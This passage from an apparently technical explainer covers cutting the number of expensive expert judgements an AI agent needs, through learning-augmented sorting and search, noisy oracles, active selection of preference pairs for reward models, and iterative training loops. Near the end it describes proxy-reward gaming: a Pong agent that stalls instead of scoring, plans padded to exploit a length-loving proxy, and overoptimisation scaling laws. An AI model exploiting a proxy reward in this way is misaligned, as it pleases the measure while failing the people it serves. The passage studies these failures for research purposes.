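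The method alternates between two kinds of step. The first picks queries that split the predicted probability in half, which is close to optimal if the prediction is right but can take about as many queries as there are options if it is wrong. The second runs ordinary binary searches near both ends of the remaining range, in case the cut-off lies where the prediction put little probability. The average number of queries is on the order of $H + \log \eta$, where H is the entropy of the true distribution, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the cut-off when that distribution is known. The error η measures how much probability the prediction puts in the wrong place, and how far away. But the constants are large. For the two theories about the drug, the proven upper limit is 20 queries even with a perfect prediction, so the guarantee becomes useful only for much longer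 lists.

### Sorting with free and exact comparisons

Ranking every option takes far more comparisons than finding a cut-off. There are 1000! possible orders of 1,000 items, and each comparison can at best rule out half of those that remain. Sorting the items with no prior information therefore takes at least about 8,530 comparisons, the base-2 logarithm of 1000!. For the 100 plans the minimum is 525, which would take the expert over 1,000 hours at two hours per comparison. An expert who could score plans on a consistent scale would only need to read each one once, so sorting by comparisons suits judges whose scores are less reliable than their comparisons.

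In *Sorting with Predictions*, Bai and Coester (2023) use free "dirty" comparisons, which may be wrong, to reduce the number of expensive "clean" comparisons, which are exact. In lecture slides, they give the hypothetical example of ranking 100 molecules for a vaccine. Sorting them by paired clinical trials alone would take about 700 trials. With predictions from a machine-learning model, the target is about 150, and the final order would still be provably correct.

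Their algorithm adds the items one at a time, in random order, to a search tree. Each item in the tree has worse items on its left branch and better ones on its right. Adding an item takes three steps:

1. The agent searches for the item's place with free comparisons. It starts at the top of the tree and goes left or right at each item until it reaches an empty place.
2. The expert compares the item with its two neighbours at that place. If it doesn't belong between them, the agent goes back up the path, with further exact comparisons if necessary, until it reaches a branch where the item does belong.
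3. The agent searches down from there again, this time with exact comparisons.

For example, take seven plans whose true order, from worst to best, is A, B, C, D, E, F, G. The agent ranks them A, B, C, F, D, E, G, so it wrongly puts F below D and E. Suppose the random order is D, B, F, G, A, E, C.

| Plan added | Place found by free comparisons | Expert compares it with | Final place | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
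| D | top of the tree | – | top of the tree | 0 |
| B | below D | D | below D | 1 |
| F | between B and D | B, D | above D | 2 |
| G | above F | F | above F | 1 |
| A | below B | B | below B | 1 |
| E | between F and G | F, G, D | between D and F | 3 |
| C | between B and D | B, D | between B and D | 2 |

Because of its mistake about F, the agent goes to the wrong place twice. When it adds F, the free comparisons put F between B and D, but the expert finds F better than both. The agent goes back up to D and puts F in the empty place on the right. When the agent adds E, the free comparisons put E between F and G, but the expert finds E worse than both. The agent goes back to F. Plans in F's branch must be better than D, and the expert confirms that E is, so the agent puts E on the left of F.

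The expert makes ten comparisons in total. Without the agent's ranking, no method can guarantee sorting seven plans in fewer than 13 comparisons. If the ranking had been correct, comparing the six pairs of neighbours would have confirmed it.

Bai and Coester define the error $\eta_i$ of an item as the number of other items with which its free comparison is wrong. Here F has an error of 2, D and E each have an error of 1, and the rest have 0. The expected number of exact comparisons is at most a constant times

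$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2(\eta_i+2)$$

For the seven plans, this sum is about 9.2. If every free comparison is right, each item contributes 1 and the sum is n. If the errors are as large as possible, the sum is about n log n. For 1,000 items, the sum is 1,000 with no errors, 3,000 with an error of 6 per item, and about 9,970 if every free comparison is wrong.

The number of exact comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the error because the order is random. Suppose the search has narrowed to a branch with s items. Each is equally likely to be at the top of the branch, and at most $\eta_i$ of them would send the new item the wrong way, so the chance of a wrong turn is at most $\eta_i/s$. Wrong turns therefore tend to happen late, when only about $\eta_i$ items remain, and correcting one takes about $\log \eta_i$ exact comparisons. Benomar and Coester (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Priority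 Queues*, achieve the same kind of bound for items that arrive in any order, which suits an agent that has to rank new plans as they come in. They suggest that a classifier could provide the free comparisons, sparing people some of the work.

Bai and Coester also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. The proof counts the orders that are still possible. For example, suppose the agent ranks 1,000 items correctly except within blocks of eight, where its order may be completely wrong. No item has an error above 7, but each of the 125 blocks has 8! possible orders. Finding the correct order of all 1,000 items therefore takes at least 1,913 comparisons, less than a quarter of the 8,530 needed with no prior information.

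Bai and Coester tested their algorithm by sorting 100,000 items, some of which were "damaged". In one test, a free comparison gave a random answer if either item was damaged, and the algorithm made fewer exact comparisons than standard methods as long as no more than about 25% of the items were damaged. In another, the answer was random only if both items were damaged, and the algorithm still made fewer exact comparisons when 70% of the items were damaged. A more realistic test used old population rankings of 261 countries and regions to predict the 2010 ranking. Each prediction was a position in the list, so Bai and Coester used two other algorithms designed for such predictions. One of the two always needed the fewest comparisons, even when the old ranking was decades out of date.

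### The three guarantees

Designers of algorithms that use predictions usually want three guarantees, which *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) lists as consistency, robustness and smoothness. Consistency means the algorithm needs few queries when the predictions are good. Robustness means it does no worse than a standard algorithm when the predictions are bad. Smoothness means its performance declines gradually as the predictions get worse, so a few small errors don't cancel the whole benefit.

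Bai and Coester's algorithm has all three. It is very robust, because even with terrible predictions a version of it needs only slightly more exact comparisons than quicksort, a standard sorting method, when the list is very long. Quicksort averages about 11,000 comparisons on 1,000 items. A general way to get robustness is to have a standard algorithm and the one that uses predictions take turns, and stop when either finishes. The total number of comparisons is then at most about twice what the better one needs alone.

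Consistency and robustness can conflict when an action based on a prediction is hard to undo. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give the example of a skier who can rent skis by the day or buy them, but doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a prediction, she can guarantee that she spends at most twice the least she could have spent with hindsight. If she puts a certain amount of trust in a forecast, she spends at most 1.5 times that minimum when the forecast is exactly right, but up to three times when it is wrong.

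*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a searcher who walks along a line to find a target in an unknown direction. One setting of the best known strategy guarantees a walk of at most three times the shortest distance if the prediction is right and nine times if it is wrong. Another setting changes these limits to two and ten.

### Sorting when part of the order is known

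If the expert has already compared some of the plans, and T complete orders are consistent with those verdicts, any method needs at least $\log_2 T$ more comparisons in the worst case. For example, if the expert has sorted two separate lists of four plans each, there are 70 ways to merge them, so merging takes at least seven more comparisons in the worst case. Sorting all eight plans from scratch would take at least 16.

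Ideally, a query would rule out half of the remaining orders, but such a query doesn't always exist. If the agent knows only that A is worse than B, a third plan C can go in three places, and comparing C with A or B leaves either one order or two. A 1968 conjecture holds that there is always a comparison that leaves between one third and two thirds of the orders, whatever the answer. The conjecture is still unproven, but Kahn and Saks proved a slightly weaker version in 1984, with limits of 3/11 and 8/11 (recounted in Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues, 2024, *Fast and Simple Sorting Using Partial Information*). That version is enough to sort with a number of comparisons proportional to $\log T$.

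It remained hard to compute which comparison to make, since Kahn and Saks's method takes exponential time. Haeupler and colleagues give a fast algorithm that still needs only a constant multiple of $\log T$ comparisons. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024) shows that an agent that examines too little of the known order beforehand must make more of the expensive comparisons later. Examining the known order thoroughly makes sense when an expert's time costs far more than computing time.

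All these methods assume that the known comparisons are correct. An agent can safely use the expert's past verdicts as input, if those are reliable, but not its whole internal ranking. If one input comparison is false, the true order is not among the T possibilities, and further queries cannot recover it.

### Finding only the top plans

An agent needs 99 exact comparisons to prove which of 100 plans is best, because each of the other 99 must lose at least once. Having a correct internal ranking doesn't reduce this number. Confirming that whole ranking also takes 99 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours. To use fewer queries, the agent must accept some risk of error or have reliable limits on how wrong its own scores can be.

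*Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) describes a way to find the best k options exactly. The agent first gives each option a range that almost certainly contains its true value. It then accepts the options whose ranges are clearly above the cut-off for the top k, rejects those clearly below it, and has the expert score only the rest.

Suppose a laboratory can fund thirty of the 100 plans, their true values are evenly spread from 0.01 to 1, and the agent knows each value to within 0.05. Oettershagen proves that the expert has to score only plans within four times that margin of the thirtieth-best value, here at most 41 plans. If the agent knows the values to within 0.025, the limit falls to 21. An improved version, ACE, repeatedly considers the least secure plan in the current selection and the strongest challenger outside it. It asks the expert to score whichever is more uncertain, and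 stops when the selected plan is certain to be at least as good as the challenger. ACE has the same worst-case limit but needed fewer expert scores in practice.

These ranges come from averaging many of the internal preference's scores, which assumes that their errors cancel out. The errors don't cancel out if the preference always overrates a certain kind of plan. Averaging more scores then gives a narrow range around the wrong value, and the agent may never ask the expert about such a plan.

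### When the expert's answers are noisy

So far we have assumed that the expert is always right. If each answer is right only 80% of the time, a ten-query binary search finds the correct cut-off 11% of the time, because all ten answers must be right.

The simplest remedy is to repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. Suppose each answer is independently right with probability p, where p is above one half. A fraction 1 − p of the answers is wrong on average, and the majority can be wrong only if this fraction reaches one half, which is p − ½ above its average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a deviation after m repeats:

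$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$$

This is at most 5% when $m$ is at least $\ln 20 / (2(p-\tfrac12)^2)$, which gives 150 repeats at 60% reliability and 17 at 80%. The inequality overestimates the repeats needed; exact calculation gives about 65 and 7. But a search makes many comparisons, so each needs a lower error rate. To keep the chance of any error in a ten-step search below 5% at 80% reliability, 30 repeats per step are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, or 300 queries in all.

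Repeating a question helps only if the errors are independent. Bai and Coester distinguish independent errors from recurrent noise, where asking again always gives the same answer. Asking several experts helps with individual mistakes but not with ones they all share.

Near ties take the most queries to settle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 gives the better plan a 73% chance of winning each comparison, and the agent needs 29 repeats by Hoeffding's inequality. With a gap of 0.1, the chance falls to 52.5% and the agent needs about 2,400 repeats. It would use over 80 times as many queries to avoid a mistake a tenth as large, so it should usually leave such pairs unresolved and take either plan. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators and an Application to Density Estimation* (2016) likewise counts any option within a set distance of the best as a success.

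If at most E answers are false, the agent can ask each question 2E + 1 times and the majority will always be right. A search among 1,024 versions with one possible false answer then takes up to 30 queries. The agent can use far fewer queries by moving on before each step is certain, because later answers can expose an earlier false one. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, analyses an algorithm by Rivest and colleagues that does this, and proves that its number of queries grows only in proportion to log n + E, where n is the number of versions.

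The minimum again comes from counting. With u questions and at most one false answer, either all the answers are true or one of the u is false, so there are u + 1 possibilities for each cut-off. All 1,024 × (u + 1) cases must fit into the $2^u$ possible sets of answers, so u must be at least 14. The algorithm needs at most 15. The table extends the calculation to more false answers. Its last column gives the chance that an expert who is wrong 10% of the time gives more false answers than the limit allows during the search.

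| False answers allowed | Queries if every question is repeated | Queries needed by the best method | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14–15 | 45% |
| 3 | 70 | 21–24 | 21% |
| 5 | 110 | 27–32 | 9% |

The agent therefore has to allow for more false answers than it expects on average. Even the 9% is probably too low, because an expert errs most often on close cases, and most questions in a binary search are about doses near the cut-off. If the doses there are almost equally good, the agent can stop as soon as the range is narrow and choose any dose in it.

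## Choosing which judgements to buy during training

When developers use the expert's verdicts to train a proxy reward model rather than to search a list, they have to decide what to ask about a plan and which plans to ask about.

### Scores or comparisons

A comparison takes the expert two hours of reading and a score takes one, so the expert can give twice as many scores as comparisons in the same time. Christiano still argued for comparisons in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, because how good he thinks an action is depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done.

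Scores also have to meet two conflicting demands. They must reflect slight differences in quality, or training will not reward small improvements, and they must be very consistent from one judgement to the next. Suppose the expert's scores drift by about one point from day to day, and a revised plan is 0.3 points better than the original. If the expert scores the two plans on different days, the revision gets the higher score only 58% of the time. Comparing the two plans side by side avoids the drift. Christiano thought comparisons would help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

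However, comparisons can form a cycle. An expert may prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they focus on a different quality in each pair. No set of scores fits all three preferences, and a Bradley–Terry model gives the plans equal scores if each preference appears equally often in the data.

Christiano proposes treating the verdicts as a zero-sum game. Two players each name a plan, and the player whose plan the expert prefers wins a point from the other. The minimax equilibrium is a strategy, usually partly random, that no opponent can beat on average. For the cycle above, it plays each plan a third of the time. It never plays a fourth plan that loses to all the others, and if one plan beats every other, it always plays that one.

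The strength of each preference can change the mixture. Suppose A beats B by 0.8, while B beats C and C beats A by only 0.4 each. The equilibrium mixture is then half C and a quarter each of A and B. C gets the largest share because A's large win over B makes A a strong choice, and C beats A.

Developers can train one model to play both sides of the game instead of solving the game separately. Training adjusts the model towards answers that beat its other answers. If training converges, it converges to the equilibrium. Christiano considered this result acceptable for most purposes, because no alternative reliably outperforms an option played at equilibrium.

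### Rules for choosing a pair

Developers usually have far more pairs than the expert can compare, and the standard practice is to pick pairs at random. To choose better, they need to estimate how much the reward model would learn from the expert's verdict on each pair. They can do this with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same verdicts but started from different random settings. The models tend to agree on questions that past verdicts have settled.

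Suppose four reward models each predict the probability that the expert will prefer the first plan in a pair.

| Pair | Four predictions | Average | Uncertainty | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical plans | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 bits |
| Two different methods | 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.0925 | 0.29 bits |
| A strong plan and a weak one | 0.95, 0.85, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0025 | 0.02 bits |

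Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose average prediction p is closest to 50%, or equivalently the one with the highest p(1 − p). Here it picks the pair of near-identical plans, which is a poor choice because all four models already predict about 50% for that pair.

A variance rule picks the pair on which the models' predictions differ most. For the two different methods, the predictions differ from their average of 0.55 by 0.35, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.35, so the variance, which is the average of the squares, is 0.0925. Uncertainty is this variance plus the average of each model's p(1 − p), which measures the noise the models predict in the expert's answer. For the different methods, the uncertainty is 0.248, of which 0.093 is variance and 0.155 is noise. For the near-identical plans, almost all of the 0.250 is noise.

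Information gain makes the same separation using entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the plans that use different methods, this is 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29 bits. If the expert then prefers the first plan, the combined weight of the two models that predicted this rises from 50% to 77%. An answer about the near-identical plans would barely change the weights.

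A fourth rule picks the pair with the largest predicted gap in quality, here the strong plan and the weak one. The answer will probably improve the reward model only a little, but the pair may be a good training example for the agent.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, chose queries by information gain because entropy alone favours questions with noisy answers. They asked a simulated user to choose between reward functions. An informative query can be about options that nobody would choose. In their example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a direct one at $7. Because the program never picked an overnight flight, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them. Asking her to choose between two second-best flights, one of them overnight, reveals the missing preference.

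In the tests, the program had to identify the user's reward function among a million candidates. A query with five options gives at most 2.3 bits of information, so this takes at least nine queries. Over 20 queries, choosing queries by information gain did much better than choosing them at random. Its lead grew as the remaining uncertainty shrank, because random queries became less likely to reduce it.

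### Optimal design and near ties

Optimal experimental design plans a set of queries together. It describes each pair by a list of features, such as differences in sample size or cost, and assumes that the score gap is a weighted sum of these features, so an answer about one pair also gives information about others. A D-optimal design makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible, while a G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's gap.

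Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both designs consider only how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the agent already knows which option is better. It doesn't know this for the second pair, because that range includes zero. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and queries the pair with the highest result. In this example, it queries the second pair, which gets 0.3, while the first gets −1.

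The paper compares the two approaches on an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap ε and the others have a gap of 1. Up to constants and logarithms, a rule that uses only the width needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ queries, because it narrows every pair's range equally. The paper's rule needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 queries versus 200.

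A second, more elaborate algorithm comes with a guarantee that depends on the particular set of pairs. Its leading term is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{z}\ \frac{v_\lambda(z)}{g(z)^2}$$

Here λ is the share of queries given to each pair, $v_\lambda(z)$ is the resulting variance of the estimate for pair z, and g(z) is that pair's true gap. The best allocation makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they did not establish any saving when most pairs were easy. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, their leading term is at most this limit multiplied by a factor that depends on the largest gap. The factor is about 3 if that gap is 3 and about 50 if it is 6.

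The guarantee assumes the goal is to get every pair right, even near ties, but an agent that only needs good plans can usually leave those unresolved. Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data, but leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained with it.

Near ties matter more when the aim is a complete ranking. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, ranked 100 simulated items with a method called Swiss InfoGain. As in a Swiss chess tournament, each round pairs items according to the results so far. The method chooses pairs that maximise p(1 − p), which is uncertainty sampling rather than information gain, despite the name. It stops when no informative pairs remain.

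The tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 before its estimates correlated better with the true values. But developers can prepare all the random pairs in advance, whereas in a tournament they have to wait for each round's results. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos trained no language model, so their experiment shows that a tournament can rank a fixed list with fewer comparisons, but not whether the reward model would judge new items better.

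### Matching 200,000 choices with 20,000

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, on choices by a simulated human. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored two responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring one over the other, and chose between them at random with that probability.

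The training set had 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and the simulator made one choice per prompt. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues calculated how often the simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 other prompts. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collects all the choices on the original model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model.
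- Periodic training does the same, but collects new choices from the latest language model after every 400 batches of 64 prompts.
- Online training updates both models after every batch. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, and the simulator compares a random two.
- Information-directed exploration is online training with a different choice of pair. It queries the pair, out of the 120 possible, on which the reward models disagree most.

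The last algorithm uses an ensemble of 100 reward models and chooses which judgements to request by the variance in the table above. Training 100 full models would take a great deal of compute, so the members share one large network and differ only in small networks on top of it. These increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. Of the 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing a pair at random can easily waste a query on two responses that mean the same thing.

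Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training on 200,000. Two changes contributed to this tenfold reduction. First, online training collects choices between the current model's responses, so the reward model learns about the kind of response it will have to score next. Second, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered after a certain amount of training. If that number were 0.05, a signal of +0.2 would become +0.25, and −0.2 would become −0.15.

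The other change is query selection. The fair comparison is with online training on random pairs, which already includes frequent updates and the adjusted signal. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring large gains, so selection accounts for only part of the factor of ten. Periodic training does little to help separate the two effects at 20,000 choices, because its first update comes after 25,600 choices.

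They also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million choices achieving as much as a billion. This projection extrapolates from a curve with two adjustable parameters, and a billion choices is 5,000 times the number of training prompts. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison with the original model. If either levelled off before then, the projected saving would be quite different.

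### Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting pairs of answers by rules based on uncertainty can do worse than selecting them at random. For each prompt, the researchers collected answers from 30 language models, predicted their quality with an ensemble, and selected one pair for a large language model to judge. They used the selected pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

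The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale of 0 to 100. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for the language model or 2 points for the reward model.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
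| DTS: two answers likely to be best | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS: one likely best, one likely worst | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| MaxMin: best and worst after judging all | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small model's answers | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Of the two new methods, DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer from the ensemble's predictions and pairs the highest with the lowest. DeltaUCB allows for uncertainty by choosing the pair whose score gap would be largest in the best case. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original dataset.

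The older rules did what their designers intended, which was to find the best option in a list. Teaching a language model to produce better answers is a different task. DTS, for example, finds good answers, but a comparison of two good answers gives the model little to learn from.

DeltaQwen uses no judge. It assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better answers than one from the same family with 0.6 billion. This ranking produced the best language model in the table but the worst reward model, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. DeltaQwen also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models.

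For DPO on common tasks, most of the benefit seems to come from a clear contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, which the internal preference can often supply without querying the judge. The judge's verdicts are more valuable for training a reward model that has to rank answers from many sources.

### When the free signal is the model's own belief

For a mathematics problem with no answer key, a language model can write several solutions and treat the most common answer as correct. This majority vote is an internal preference that training can use as a label without querying the evaluator. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on such labels improved performance at first and then made it collapse. As training reinforced the model's wrong answers, its majority votes became less accurate. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training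 stayed stable.

They then asked which labels are most worth correcting. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem, five of them "12" and three "15". Training on the majority label encourages the first five and discourages the other three. If 15 is correct, that signal is exactly backwards. If neither answer is correct, the true signal is zero, because all eight answers are equally wrong.

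Wang and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the training signal from the true label and the one from the majority label. Here the error is 5.7 if 15 is correct, 2.8 if both answers are wrong, and 0 if 12 is correct. A wrong label is therefore most harmful when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

The distance is unknown until someone buys the true label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One classifier first estimates whether each majority vote is correct, and training keeps the most reliable votes as free labels. A second classifier then predicts the distance for the remaining problems. CARE buys true labels for those with the largest predicted distances and drops the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen3 models of three sizes, with true labels for 20% of the problems unless stated otherwise.

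| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels where the answers vary most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True labels where the distance is largest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying true labels for a random fifth of the problems brought almost no improvement over free labels alone, and choosing the problems with the most varied answers instead was no better overall. CARE did better than even the fourth row, a hypothetical benchmark that requires knowing every true label in advance.

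The reason is probably how CARE handles the problems for which it doesn't request labels. The methods in the second, third and fourth rows still trained on majority votes for the other 80% of problems, including votes that were wrong. When Wang and colleagues discarded those votes and trained only on the true labels, all three methods improved. Selection also helps, since CARE got worse when it chose at random which unreliable problems to request labels for. But an agent whose internal preference is often wrong may gain more by ignoring it in doubtful cases than by choosing its queries better.

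### Studies where random choice holds up

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested selection with a proxy that learns from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The proxy, a small language model (Qwen3-8B), graded short stories, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, served as the expert. The proxy's prompt contained either a few stories with the expert's full written judgements or a grading guide written from about ten such judgements.

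They tried three ways of choosing stories for the prompt from a pool of about 100. The first picked stories at random. The second had the small model grade each story ten times and took those whose grades varied most relative to their average. The third took the stories on which the small model and the expert disagreed most, so the expert had to judge the whole pool first.

Neither selective rule made the proxy agree better with the expert than random choice did, either at the start or after the language model had trained against the proxy for a while. The difference in quality between two prompts written from the same stories was larger than the differences between the three rules' average results. Writing several prompts and keeping the best one was therefore more useful in this setting than searching for better examples.

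An earlier study did change the proxy's weights and still found only a small effect. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought about 1,700 judgements from a GPT model and used them to train a proxy, which then labelled about nine times as many pairs. When the queries were chosen at random, this method raised the language model's scores by more than one percentage point on two tests. Training directly on the judgements, without a proxy, raised them by less than 0.1 points.

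Replacing random choice with a rule for variety added 0.3 to 0.6 points on a test of general knowledge. The rule spreads the queries out so that every unjudged item is fairly similar to at least one judged item. Most of the overall benefit came from training a proxy and from asking about the language model's own responses, both of which work with random queries.

### What could explain the difference

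The number of labels alone doesn't predict when selection works, though it varies widely between studies. Ye and Benton put at most ten judgements into a prompt, while Asghari and colleagues had up to 20,000 choices and could revise their selection after every 64. With few labels, random variation can easily hide a small advantage. But Mindermann and colleagues found a large advantage within 20 queries, and Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax was worse than random choice with 60,000 pairs.

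Ye and Benton's result may be partly due to their proxy learning from a prompt instead of through weight updates. Their second rule could have failed because repeated grades from one model are a poor measure of uncertainty. A proxy that always overrates sad endings will do so ten times in a row. The third rule avoids this problem by finding the proxy's mistakes directly, but it didn't help either. This suggests that the result was limited by how much the proxy could learn from a handful of examples, whichever ones they were. Weight updates alone don't make selection work, though, as the small gain in Chen and colleagues' study shows.

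All of these experiments used simulated judges or existing answer keys, but the kind of simulation might explain why their results disagree. Selection by uncertainty or information gain did best in the studies by Asghari, Mindermann, Chouliaras and their respective co-authors. In all three, the simulated judge used a formula much like the one the learning method assumed, so the method's estimates of noise were about right. In the studies by Ye and Benton, Chen and colleagues, and Melikidze and colleagues, the judges were language models that wrote or scored evaluations, and their errors may not follow such a formula. Human experts are probably more like these language models. The evidence that the kind of simulation matters is weak, though, because there are only three studies on each side and they differ in many other ways.

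How much selection helps also depends on the candidate responses. Asghari and colleagues drew all 16 responses to a prompt from one model, so many random pairs were nearly identical and selection could avoid many uninformative comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 models, where even random pairs usually differ.

The most useful difference between the two studies may be how they use a pair after the judge has compared it. In DPO, the language model trains on the same pairs that the judge compares, and uncertain pairs are often poor training data. Asghari and colleagues query the pair with the greatest disagreement to improve the reward model. They then train the language model mainly on other pairs, each made up of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. These pairs have a large predicted gap and need no verdict from the judge. On this reading, the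 two studies don't conflict, and a developer should ask the judge about disputed pairs and let the proxy label the clear ones.

### Deciding what to buy

At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per human judgement, 200,000 judgements cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The savings from a tenfold reduction would easily cover an ensemble and the extra responses. But if each judgement takes an expert two hours, even 20,000 amount to about 20 years of full-time work. Developers who need that kind of expert will be working with tens or hundreds of judgements, and the evidence that selection helps is weakest at that scale.

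With so few verdicts, a reasonable default is to draw plans at random from the current agent's output, discard near-duplicates, and put the remaining effort into how the proxy uses the verdicts. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of how often the proxy is wrong, unlike a sample of disputed cases.

With thousands of verdicts, developers can test selection on their own task. They can alternate between random pairs and pairs chosen by the ensemble from the start, train a separate reward model on each half, and compare the two models on a new set of random pairs. This is fairer than using the first 1,000 queries on random pairs and the next 1,000 on chosen pairs, because the second group would benefit from a better reward model. With 500 pairs in the comparison set, the margin of error on each model's accuracy is about four percentage points, so a gain as small as the one Chen and colleagues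 found would not show up.

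## Alternating between the internal preference and the costly evaluator

Whichever plans the expert judges first, the verdicts describe what the agent was producing at the time. Training against a proxy reward model changes the agent's output, so the proxy soon has to score plans unlike any the expert has read. Developers therefore often train in a loop:

1. They train the agent to produce outputs that the proxy scores highly.
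2. They stop, either after a fixed number of training steps or when the evaluator's score begins to fall.
3. The evaluator judges a sample of the agent's new outputs.
4. They update the proxy with these verdicts and return to step 1.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, training the agent, querying people and updating the learned reward ran at the same time. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, taking three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agent did nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as one trained on the true reward. The video games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In all, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

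The researchers also tried collecting all the verdicts at the start of training. On Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so rallies became very long. This is probably because a beginner rarely scores, so the early clips contained few examples of winning a point.

### Why old verdicts stop being enough

Suppose the expert has read plans of 500 to 1,000 words and preferred the longer ones because they gave more detail. The proxy learns to add a point for every extra 100 words. Training then produces 3,000-word plans, which the proxy scores 20 points higher than 1,000-word plans but the expert finds padded. The expert's verdicts were all correct, and more verdicts on plans of 500 to 1,000 words would only confirm the proxy's rule, so the expert has to read some of the 3,000-word plans to correct it.

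This differs from ordinary noise in the proxy. In the earlier shortlist calculation, the correlation between the agent's scores and the true values was the same throughout the list, so a plan with a higher score was always better on average, though by less than the score suggested. If the proxy's score is the true value plus independent noise, and the value and noise follow bell curves with equal variance, the true value rises on average by half as much as the proxy's score. For optimisation to lower the expert's score on average, the relationship between the two scores must change as the outputs change.

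Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the larger reward model.

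To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the model's outputs have become. If every output it now writes is 55 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 55, or about 4. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the expert's score rose above its starting level by about

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

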